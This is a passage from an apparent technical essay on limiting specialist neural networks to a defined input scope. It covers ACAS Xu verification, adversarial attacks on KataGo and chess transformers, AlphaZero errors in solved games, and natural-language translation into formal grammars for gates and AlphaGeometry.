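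Part of the cause is that the network learns never to output the unused names. The vectors that represent those names also become almost identical, so the network can hardly tell them apart. Lazić and colleagues prove that this happens under simplified training with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Once the network gives the unused names very low probability, almost nothing pushes their vectors apart, and weight decay keeps shrinking the differences between them. Models handled new names when Lazić and colleagues froze or repeatedly reset these vectors and also either trained on many different names or gave the network a direct way to copy its input.

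A check against the generator's actual list of names would reject names the generator never uses, but a looser grammar that accepts any name would let them through. Because the names have no meaning in these problems, a program could also replace unfamiliar names with familiar ones before passing the problem to the specialist, then restore the originals in the answer.

### Proving properties of a whole scope

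If a model's scope is small enough, its makers can use a proof that covers every input instead of relying on an average. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

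Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at similar heights. It has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its output is one of five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports that the networks' training covered distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and up to 1,200 for the other. The scope is therefore a five-dimensional box, and a gate needs only five range checks.

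*Reluplex* (2017) describes a program that proves statements about such networks. Each network has 300 units that output their input if it is positive (the unit is then "active") and zero otherwise. If we fix which units are active, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can find an input that breaks a given rule or show that none exists. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to choose the active units, too many to try. Reluplex starts with all units undecided and considers the two cases for a unit separately only when it can't make progress otherwise.

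The results for ten properties were mixed:

- If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never says that no turn is needed. Reluplex proved two properties of this kind, each on all 42 networks tested.
- If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "no turn needed" stays below a fixed limit (a lower score is better). Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on four.
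- In similar conditions, "no turn needed" is never the worst-scoring advice. This was false for 35 of 36 networks. The researchers accepted it, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.
- Four properties of individual networks were true, for example that one network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.
- One property of a single network was false, and the input that broke it showed that the network disagreed with the table.
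- Reluplex ran out of time on the last property, also about a single network.

Each proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. But people had to choose the properties, and even proving all ten wouldn't show that the networks agree with the table everywhere. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could make a proof wrong.

### Collisions despite correct-looking advice

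Reluplex checked properties of one piece of advice at a time, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran analysed the whole sequence under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of situations for the networks to handle. They then worked backwards from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same height less than 500 feet apart. For each one, they found the situations a second earlier that could have led to it and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advice this required. They repeated this second by second until no earlier situation was possible or the aircraft were out of the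 system's range. If the search got out of range, they had found a complete flight that started safely and ended in a near-collision.

The search usually found such a flight in less than a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, failed in the same situations. In one example, the system's own aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the networks turned it back in. In another, it was too slow to get away even though it started turning as soon as the other came into range. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or allowing the system to forbid a turn. The second failure looks more like the result of a badly chosen scope than of poor training. Bak and Tran analysed the networks and not the original table, so some of the collisions may come from the table.

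For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. The rounded system was unsafe at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they also found a near-collision at 964 feet per second in the system without rounding.

Random testing missed many of these inputs. Batches of 1.5 million random simulations produced about 17 near-collisions on average when both aircraft stayed at the same height. When the aircraft were approaching each other's height, the average was 0.07, so most batches produced none. In 150 million simulations of this kind, no near-collision occurred when a system's own aircraft was flying faster than 343 feet per second.

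### Where verification stands now

Verification tools have improved a lot since Reluplex, but mostly at answering narrow questions about larger networks. The annual competition for these tools had eight teams in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

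The 2026 tests include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The test for it is whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph can change its answer, so a proof covers only images very close to that photograph. The competition's image transformers have just two or three layers because larger ones are too hard to verify. The tests still include the ACAS Xu networks.

Rounding also remains a problem because many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round at every step. For 2026, the organisers tightened the rules for accepting an input as proof that a property is false. The input must now satisfy the original conditions exactly, and it can override another tool's proof only if a fixed version of the software reproduces the violation with zero tolerance. Ladner and colleagues say that results very close to a boundary can still depend on the software that runs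 the network.

Some researchers bound the probability that a network fails instead of trying to prove that it behaves correctly on every input. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a rule, rather than measuring an average. The limits hold only for the chosen distribution of inputs, so the density-ratio bound still applies if real flights follow a different distribution.

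### Checking every input and storing the mistakes

If the possible inputs form a finite list, the developers can run the network on all of them and record its mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. They compared the network with every entry in the table of correct advice and put the entries it got wrong into a smaller table. In use, the system checks the smaller table first and runs the network only if the input isn't there.

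The network and the table of its mistakes are together right on every entry of the original table by construction, but a worse network needs a larger table of mistakes. The best networks had three to five hidden layers and matched at least 97 percent of the entries. The network and its table of mistakes were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for the horizontal system, and more than ten times smaller for the vertical one.

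This comes closer to premise C than anything else in this section, but only for situations listed in the table. Real aircraft are usually between the listed positions. The system can round its inputs to the nearest listed situation, as Bak and Tran did, so that the guarantee covers the advice for the rounded situation. An earlier version of the method checked whole boxes of situations, including everything in between, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same height. Scaling up is also hard, because the full systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations as the simplified ones.

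Testing a specialist on every possible input would be feasible for a toy generator capped at six operators. The generator could produce about 86 billion different expressions, and a specialist with a million parameters could process them all in perhaps a day on one modern graphics processor. If the specialist got one in a thousand wrong, the table of mistakes would have 86 million entries, and the gate could refuse those inputs or supply correct answers stored in the table. Without the cap there are infinitely many expressions, and SimpleLogic's 10³⁶⁰ problems are also far too many to check this way.

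## Legal inputs chosen to make the model fail: Go and chess

An adversary can search for a specialist model's mistakes, which ordinary users find by accident. A membership gate doesn't stop an adversary who sends only inputs the generator could have produced. Board games are good for testing how much damage such an adversary can do, because their rules define exactly which inputs are legal.

### Why games are a clean test

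In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A short program can check whether a move is legal, and every attack described below passes that check.

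Strong Go programs learn from self-play. The first games are close to random because the network starts with random weights, and later games still include some random choices. Self-play could therefore reach almost any legal position, so a legality check is nearly the same as a membership check. But as the network improves, both sides stop making moves that it rates as bad, and the positions that follow such moves become rare in the training data. A real opponent can still play those moves to reach positions where the density ratio is enormous. The density-ratio bound then gives no useful guarantee about the program's play in those positions, even though its average performance is excellent.

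### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. The number of "visits" per move measures the amount of search. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

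Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. Their method changed ordinary self-play in three ways:

- The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
- When the adversary's search looked ahead, it took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network instead of its own.
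- The opponent got harder over time, from early versions of KataGo to the latest one, and then to the latest one with more and more search.

The first adversary exploited passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while there were still enemy stones in its territory, so it lost the points for that territory under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against passing too early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

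A new adversary trained against the patched program found a weakness that is much harder to fix. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo without the passing rule.

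| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Training it took 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo. With no further training, it also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

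One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win. Other players have since beaten several more programs the same way, so an attacker doesn't need access to the particular program under attack.

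KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when it closes into a loop. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, Wu says that KataGo solves comparable problems when no large loop is present. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu says that such loops are rare in self-play, so the network doesn't get enough data to learn them well. If Wu is right, the network learned a shortcut, and premise C fails here for much the same reason as it did for SimpleLogic.

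### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness and trained new adversaries against each defended program.

The first defence was already part of KataGo's official training. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of its self-play games started from hand-built positions containing rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8 percent as much compute as the defence, its win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent. Another version of the adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

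They also found a "gift" attack that doesn't involve rings. It relies on the "superko" rule, found in most rule sets, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids it. The attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises. The superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions, and the shape in question is usually harmless. Wu found that changing the superko rule didn't change the network's predictions for these positions. The network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids, so it had the necessary information but hadn't learned when to use it.

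The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained on a mixture of ordinary self-play and games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The last adversary, trained against that final version, beat it in 90 percent of games. Training this adversary took 26 percent as much compute as training the defended KataGo. At 65,536 visits, the adversary still won 42 percent of games.

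All nine adversaries attacked a ring of stones. They varied the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a human defender, but a network that could defend against one version couldn't reliably defend against the next.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble with a large ring, while a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer on its own self-play games, and it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. Even at 65,536 visits, it lost 78 percent of games to an adversary adapted to it. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits.

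This makes convolution an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays opponents identical to itself gains little from exploring unusual positions. Combining convolutional and transformer layers may still help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) does this, and reduced the cyclic adversary's average success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. But that was against an existing attack, and Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well until someone trained a new attack.

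### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since switched to transformers. According to its training website, the first official release to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and self-play began to move to them in late August. The website describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, but its strength ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which would seldom reveal a weakness that rarely comes up in self-play. There seems to be no published test of cyclic attacks on the new networks, and the earlier transformer's results give little reason to assume they are immune.

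The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but the match provides little evidence about rings. Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. The report describes the deciding game as a contest for territory without fierce fighting.

### Chess models that make illegal moves

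KataGo's mistakes are bad moves, which are harder to identify than illegal ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained transformers with 86 million parameters to continue chess games written as lists of moves, such as e2e4 for moving a piece from square e2 to e4. The models are never given a board, so they have to infer where the pieces are from the list.

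Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves s, and let m(s) be the move that the model plays. Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s after which at least one legal move exists.

A chess model is sound if it never breaks the rules, even if it plays terribly. One counterexample proves that a model is unsound. Soundness means something different for a gate, where it concerns the inputs the gate accepts.

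To find counterexamples, Balogh and Jelasity had each model play Black against an opponent that made only legal moves. Each game began with ten moves from a training game, and the model then always played its most probable move. In the strongest attack, the opponent ran the model on each possible legal move to find the probability of the most likely illegal reply, then played the move for which this probability was highest. For comparison, other opponents played random legal moves or the model's most probable legal moves.

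Some models were trained on random legal games, which makes them specialists in the strict sense. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 games in which these models made an illegal move.

| Training games | Training objective | Model's preferred moves | Random moves | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Next token | 41.9 | 95.4 | 99.6 |
| 2 million | Next token | 40.8 | 85.4 | 99.9 |
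| 10 million | Next token | 17.2 | 67.3 | 97.2 |
| 10 million | All legal moves | 90.0 | 87.4 | 99.2 |

On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time. If each move has a 0.25 percent chance of being illegal, a model that makes 70 moves in a game has about a 16 percent chance of making at least one illegal move, even without an adversary.

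More training data made the models more robust. The strongest attack still succeeded in nearly every game against the random-game models, but it needed more moves.

The effect of the training objective is harder to judge from the table. The usual objective trains the model to predict the next token of the game record, while the other trains it to spread its probability evenly over all the legal options. The second objective looks worse in the table, but Balogh and Jelasity consider it an improvement for models trained on random games. Game length probably explains the discrepancy. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many models, especially those trained with the second objective, became extremely unreliable once a game passed that length.

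The length limit also affects how much of the experiment's evidence counts against premise C. Games of more than 150 moves are legal, but they are outside the support because the makers of the training data discarded them. An exact gate would stop play once a game passed that limit. Some of the illegal moves in the table therefore don't count against premise C, perhaps including many that random opponents provoked. The strongest attack generally succeeded sooner, so its 97.2 percent success rate is better evidence.

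Models trained on 16 million human games at first looked much sounder. With the next-token objective, random opponents provoked an illegal move in only 10.7 percent of games, and the strongest attack succeeded in fewer than 40 percent. Balogh and Jelasity then replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves. The strongest attack's success rate rose to 67 percent after 20 random moves, 79 after 40 and 86 after 60. They argue that a model trained on good games tends to steer play back towards familiar positions, which hides how poorly it handles unfamiliar ones.

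The network's internal state often seems to contain the information needed to avoid an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity trained a simple decoder to read the position of every piece from that state, then attacked the models with moves chosen to make the decoder misread the board. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, 86 percent of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board. The model's choice of move apparently didn't depend much on this information. Training the model and the decoder together made almost no difference to soundness.

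### Solved games reveal hidden mistakes

In a solved game, an exact program can identify the best moves in any position. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used two such games, Connect Four and Chomp, to look for errors in AlphaZero's play. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

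They compared ordinary AlphaZero with a version that also learned from the solver's best moves. For each program and game, they checked 60 complete self-play games and a few dozen positions reached by random legal moves.

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in games | Correct moves from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
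| Connect Four | With solver | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

Ordinary AlphaZero got the opening move wrong in every game on both non-square Chomp boards. On square boards, it made the right move on every winning turn in the sample games. Square Chomp can be won simply by taking the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The non-square boards have no such simple strategy.

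The 10×11 results show why testing complete games isn't enough. After learning from the solver, AlphaZero played 60 games without a mistake, but it chose the wrong move in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves. An opponent who plays unusual moves can reach such positions.

Kong and colleagues also found a problem with the training signal. AlphaZero learns to evaluate a position from who won the game. In Connect Four, ordinary AlphaZero won from 117 of 814 positions that the solver classified as lost, because its opponent, the same network, failed to take advantage. During training, such a game trains the network to rate a losing position as good. As with a wrong simulator, a network can reproduce its training data faithfully and still be wrong.

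These experiments are small, with three training runs per setting, and Kong and colleagues caution against generalising to other games. A larger network with more training might make fewer mistakes, but KataGo's record suggests that an adversary could still exploit those that remain.

### Which remedies address the cause

More search makes the attacks less effective but doesn't correct the network's underlying errors. The search evaluates positions with the same network, so it overcomes an error only if it looks far enough ahead for the consequences to become obvious. The gift attack depends on a blind spot of two or three moves, and Wu notes that search fixes it more easily than it fixes rings. Against the December 2023 network, a ring attack's win rate fell from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But against the original KataGo,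 the adversary still won 72 percent of games at 10 million visits, and a search of that size takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Search seems to work better with adversarial training. One new attack on the program from the nine-round experiment won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

A legality filter on outputs would make every chess model in Balogh and Jelasity's study sound. An ordinary program would list the legal moves, and the model would play the most probable one. This takes very little computation and is worth doing whenever a program can check the rules. But the model learns nothing about the position from the filter, and the legal move it plays instead may be a blunder. The filter also removes a useful warning, since an illegal move shows that something has gone wrong. The filter wouldn't help in Go, because KataGo's moves are already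 legal. Kong and colleagues' AlphaZero also had a filter, so all the mistakes in their table are legal moves.

Scoring inputs by their likelihood under the generator wouldn't help much against these attacks either. If a generator of random chess games picks uniformly from the legal moves, an attacker's move is as probable as any other legal move in the same position. For KataGo, a gate could reject games with moves that are rare in self-play, but it would probably also reject many games played by human beginners.

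Adversarial training addresses the cause, because it makes the neglected positions more common in the training data, but it has trouble covering all their variations. Wu lists some of the ways rings differ, such as their size, whether the stones inside are alive, and how many liberties each group has. The number of combinations grows exponentially, and an adversary needs only one that the network gets wrong. Finding the attacks also takes a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender.

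Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate attacks, or replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of opponents. Such methods might bring rings into the training data even if nobody knew about them in advance, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test them.

The remaining option is to admit only solved positions. A 10×11 Chomp board has just 352,716 possible positions, counting the empty board, so the makers could run the network on all of them and store its mistakes, as Christensen and colleagues did for aircraft. Chess players already have complete tables for endgames with up to seven pieces. Restricting inputs to solved positions removes the danger of a hidden weakness, but the solver makes the network unnecessary, as with the Rubik's cube. Full-size Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, so this restriction would rule out almost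 every game that people want to play.

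## Translating ordinary language into the generator's format

Premise D is that real requests arrive in the generator's format, or that something can translate them into it faithfully. A strict parser for the toy grammar accepts only one of the requests below, although the first four ask for the same thing.

| Request | Strict parser | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| ((3+4)*5) | accepts | ((3+4)*5) |
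| (3+4)*5 | refuses | ((3+4)*5) |
| ((3 + 4) × 5) | refuses | ((3+4)*5) |
| add three and four, then multiply by five | refuses | ((3+4)*5) |
| three plus four times five | refuses | ask whether the pupil means 23 or 35 |
| the square root of seven | refuses | "no valid translation" |

The parser rejects both the fourth request and the last one because each contains a letter where the grammar requires a digit or a bracket. It can't detect that only one of them is a homework problem. A few lines of code could remove spaces, replace × and add missing outer brackets, but they couldn't handle all the ways of asking for the same sum in English. Designers therefore put a translator, usually a language model, in front of the parser. It turns ordinary language into a canonical form, the single expression in the generator's format that stands for a request, however the user worded it.

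The last two requests have no single canonical form. By the usual convention, "three plus four times five" means (3+(4*5)), or 23, but a pupil reading (3+4)*5 aloud might use the same words. No toy expression equals the square root of seven, because every toy expression has a whole-number value.

### Synchronous grammars

A synchronous grammar produces a formal expression and an English sentence together. Each rule has a formal side and an English side, and the program applies both at once:

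- E becomes `3` and "three", and likewise for the other digits
- E becomes `(E₁+E₂)` and "the sum of E₁ and E₂"
- E becomes `(E₁*E₂)` and "the product of E₁ and E₂"

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) write this kind of rule as N → ⟨α, β⟩ in *From Paraphrasing to Semantic Parsing*, where N is the symbol to replace and α and β are the two sides. Every symbol in α that still needs replacing has a partner in β. In the toy rules, the small numbers mark the partners.

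To produce `((3+4)*5)`, the program starts with the product rule, which gives `(E₁*E₂)` and "the product of E₁ and E₂". It then applies the sum rule to E₁ in both versions and fills in the digits. The resulting English is "the product of the sum of three and four and five". This is clumsy, but it has only one parse, so a program can convert it back into the formal expression.

More natural English can remove this property. If the rules used "E₁ plus E₂" and "E₁ times E₂", both ((3+4)*5) and (3+(4*5)) would become "three plus four times five".

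The English side is useful because people and language models can match a request to a clumsy sentence more easily than to code.

### From crowd workers to constrained decoding

Wang, Berant and Liang (2015), in *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, used a synchronous grammar to build a translator for a new database when there were no real questions to learn from. Their method has four steps:

1. A developer spends about half an hour writing a phrase for each kind of fact in the database, such as "publication date".
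2. A general-purpose grammar combines these into formal queries, each with an English counterpart such as "article that has the largest publication date".
3. Crowd workers reword the English, for instance as "what is the newest published article?"
4. A model learns from the rewordings to pick the query whose English side best matches a new question.

The parser averaged 59 percent accuracy across eight subject areas, on questions from crowd workers who had seen the grammar's sentences. Wang and colleagues also asked people to make up calendar queries freely, and got 181 usable ones. The grammar could express only 52 percent of them. A fifth of the queries used relative times ("What time is my next meeting?"), and some had nothing to do with calendars ("When does my Verizon data plan start over?"). The parser got 46 percent of the expressible queries right, or about a quarter of all 181.

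In *Don't paraphrase, detect!*, Herzig and Berant (2019) measured this gap for questions about geography and research papers. Parsers trained on crowd workers' rewordings got 51.3 percent of real questions right, compared with 84.9 percent for parsers trained on real questions. The difference in wording alone lowered accuracy by about 9 points. Crowd workers stay close to the sentence they are given, so their rewordings differ from what real users type, such as "Most recent deep learning papers."

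Missing query patterns lowered accuracy more. The parsers were right on 79 percent of geography questions and 66 percent of research paper questions when the generated training data included the query pattern the question needed, but on only 11 and 5 percent when it didn't. The grammar also produced a very different mix of queries from the real ones. More than half of the generated queries contained a negation, compared with 1 percent of the real ones.

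Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, used a general language model, GPT-3, as the translator. For each request, they showed it up to 20 similar requests with their translations. They also used constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, a program discards every token that could not come next in a valid output. After `((3+4)`, for example, only `+` and `*` remain.

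The table shows GPT-3's accuracy on a sample of the questions from 2015, averaged over the eight subjects.

| Output | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar's English | 63% | 77% |
| Formal query | 51% | 66% |

Constrained decoding guarantees a valid query, but the query can still have the wrong meaning. One request was for "meetings that are not attended by alice". GPT-3 translated it correctly into the grammar's English, as "meeting whose attendee is not alice". When it wrote the formal query directly, it used = instead of !=, so the query matched important meetings that Alice does attend. Shin and colleagues suspect that the model was more likely to keep the word "not" than to produce the symbol. A membership check would accept the wrong query because it is well-formed.

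With later models, using the grammar's English instead of formal queries made less difference. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code* (Shin and Van Durme, 2021) repeated the experiment with Codex, a model trained on program code as well as text. Codex scored 78.5 percent with the grammar's English and 75.0 percent with formal queries. Some designers still use an intermediate form. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026), a model writes the intermediate form, and a fixed mapping converts it into a logic for statements about time.

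### When the membership check can't refuse anything

If a constrained translator sits in front of the gate, the membership check accepts everything, because the gate checks only the translator's output, which always follows the grammar. Even if a user types a recipe or a threat, the gate receives a valid expression.

Suppose a pupil asks for the square root of seven. The translator's first token has to be a digit or an opening bracket. Without this constraint, the model might give 99.9 percent of the probability to the start of an apology, 0.08 percent to `7` and 0.02 percent to a bracket. The decoder discards the apology and picks `7`, which is already a complete expression. The gate accepts it, the specialist returns 7, and the pupil may well believe that 7 is the answer.

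The translator therefore must be able to answer "no valid translation". The designer can add this answer to the translator's grammar as an alternative to E and have the gate treat it as a refusal. This step is still necessary with commercial tools for constrained output. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a model's response always fits the developer's format unless the model refuses for safety reasons or runs out of space. A square root raises no safety concern, so the developer has to build the option of declining into the format.

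With this option, the language model decides what to refuse, so the designer will probably need varied examples of requests it should refuse. A membership gate alone doesn't require these examples.

Another option is to leave the translator unconstrained and let the gate reject malformed output. The model might then write `sqrt(7)`, which the gate would reject, but the gate would also reject many legitimate requests. For a request about important meetings, unconstrained GPT-3 wrote "whose label is important" where the grammar required "that is important". An unconstrained model could also write `7` instead of `sqrt(7)`.

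A translator can make three kinds of error:

- **False refusal:** it finds no translation for a request that has one, such as "add three and four, then multiply by five".
- **Wrong translation:** it gives an in-scope request a valid form with a different meaning, as in the query about Alice.
- **Forced translation:** it turns an out-of-scope request into the nearest valid form, as when the square root of seven becomes 7.

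A false refusal is a nuisance, but the user knows about it and can reword the request. Wrong and forced translations are worse for reliability, because the user gets a confident answer to a different question. A translator that declines more readily will make fewer forced translations but more false refusals.

### AlphaGeometry's language

AlphaGeometry is a specialist model whose users have to translate their problems. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran its generator on nearly a billion sets of random premises. For each conclusion that the symbolic engine deduced, the program traced which premises were needed. Removing duplicates left 100 million theorems with proofs, which they used to train a language model with 151 million parameters from scratch.

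AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people first had to translate each one into the system's formal language. A symbolic engine does all the deduction. If the engine can't find a proof, a language model suggests an extra point to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again.

Translation often means restating the problem. A textbook might ask for a proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. In an example from *LeanGeo* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the formal version draws a segment from A to B and then puts C on the circle around A that passes through B. This makes AC equal to AB, though the original problem has no circle. The toy equivalent would be to write "twelve plus three" as ((6+6)+3), which brings a legitimate request into the generator's support.

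In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the original language, which had nine basic statements, such as "these two lines are parallel" or "these four points are on one circle". The new version can also express questions about the size of an angle, linear equations between lengths or angles, moving points, and points defined by three or more conditions. The table covers all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which make 50 formal problems because some have several parts.

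| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the language can express | 66% | 88% |
| Problems solved | 27 of 50 (54%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |

(Trinh and colleagues gave 75 percent as the original language's coverage, but they left out combinatorial geometry.)

AlphaGeometry2 failed on two of the 44 problems that its language can express. Its other six failures were on problems outside the language, which still cannot state problems with three-dimensional figures, inequalities, non-linear equations or an arbitrary number of points. These limits can help restrict how the model is used, because a membership check excludes solid geometry without anyone having to list it. But a translator that can't reject a problem might turn a question about a pyramid into one about a triangle.

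(AlphaGeometry2 satisfies premise A only in part. Some of its language models started from Gemini models that had already learned mathematics from ordinary text.)

Even careful human translation can lose part of a problem. The first problem of the 2004 IMO asks for a proof that a point P lies between B and C. AlphaGeometry's solution shows only that P is on the line through B and C, so it proves less than the problem asked.

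Chervonyi and colleagues also tried automatic translation. They showed Gemini several dozen examples, then had it translate each problem five times and merge the results. This worked for 33 of the 44 expressible problems, with almost no mistakes on the easier ones. Without human translators, the system could have attempted at most 33 of the 50 problems in correct form, fewer than the 42 it solved using human translations.

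### How often language models get the translation right

In *NL2AGBench*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on translating English geometry problems into AlphaGeometry's language. They chose 48 of the 231 problems that the AlphaGeometry project had already translated by hand, leaving out those that took too long to run. Each model received the language's definitions, some handwritten rules and one problem, and had to return a single translation. In a second round, the models also saw 54 worked examples. The table shows the percentage of translations that AlphaGeometry ran successfully.

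| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 62.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Grok-3 | 52.1 | 62.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 23 |

Three smaller open models scored zero in both rounds. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what a translator can do now.

Xiao and colleagues divide the failures into syntax errors and logic errors. In one syntax error, a model reflected a point without giving the two points that define the mirror line. In another, it defined a point in terms of itself. Constrained decoding could prevent many such errors. Much of the improvement from the worked examples came from avoiding them.

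A logic error is a translation that follows the rules of the formal language but doesn't match the problem. For example, one model's translation put a triangle's right angle at A but set the goal as proving that the angle at B was a right angle. AlphaGeometry can't prove this, so it froze. The benchmark counts any run that produces nothing new for five minutes as a logic error.

This method catches translations that AlphaGeometry can't handle, but if a model replaces the original theorem with a different one that AlphaGeometry can prove, the benchmark counts the translation as correct. The scores may therefore overstate how often models translate faithfully. A gate has the same limitation, since a successful run shows only that the formal problem makes sense.

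Fine-tuning taught the smaller models to write plausible-looking code, but the code often described the wrong figure. This is a problem for a gate, because the models make fewer of the errors it can detect but still make errors it can't.

### Checking the translation

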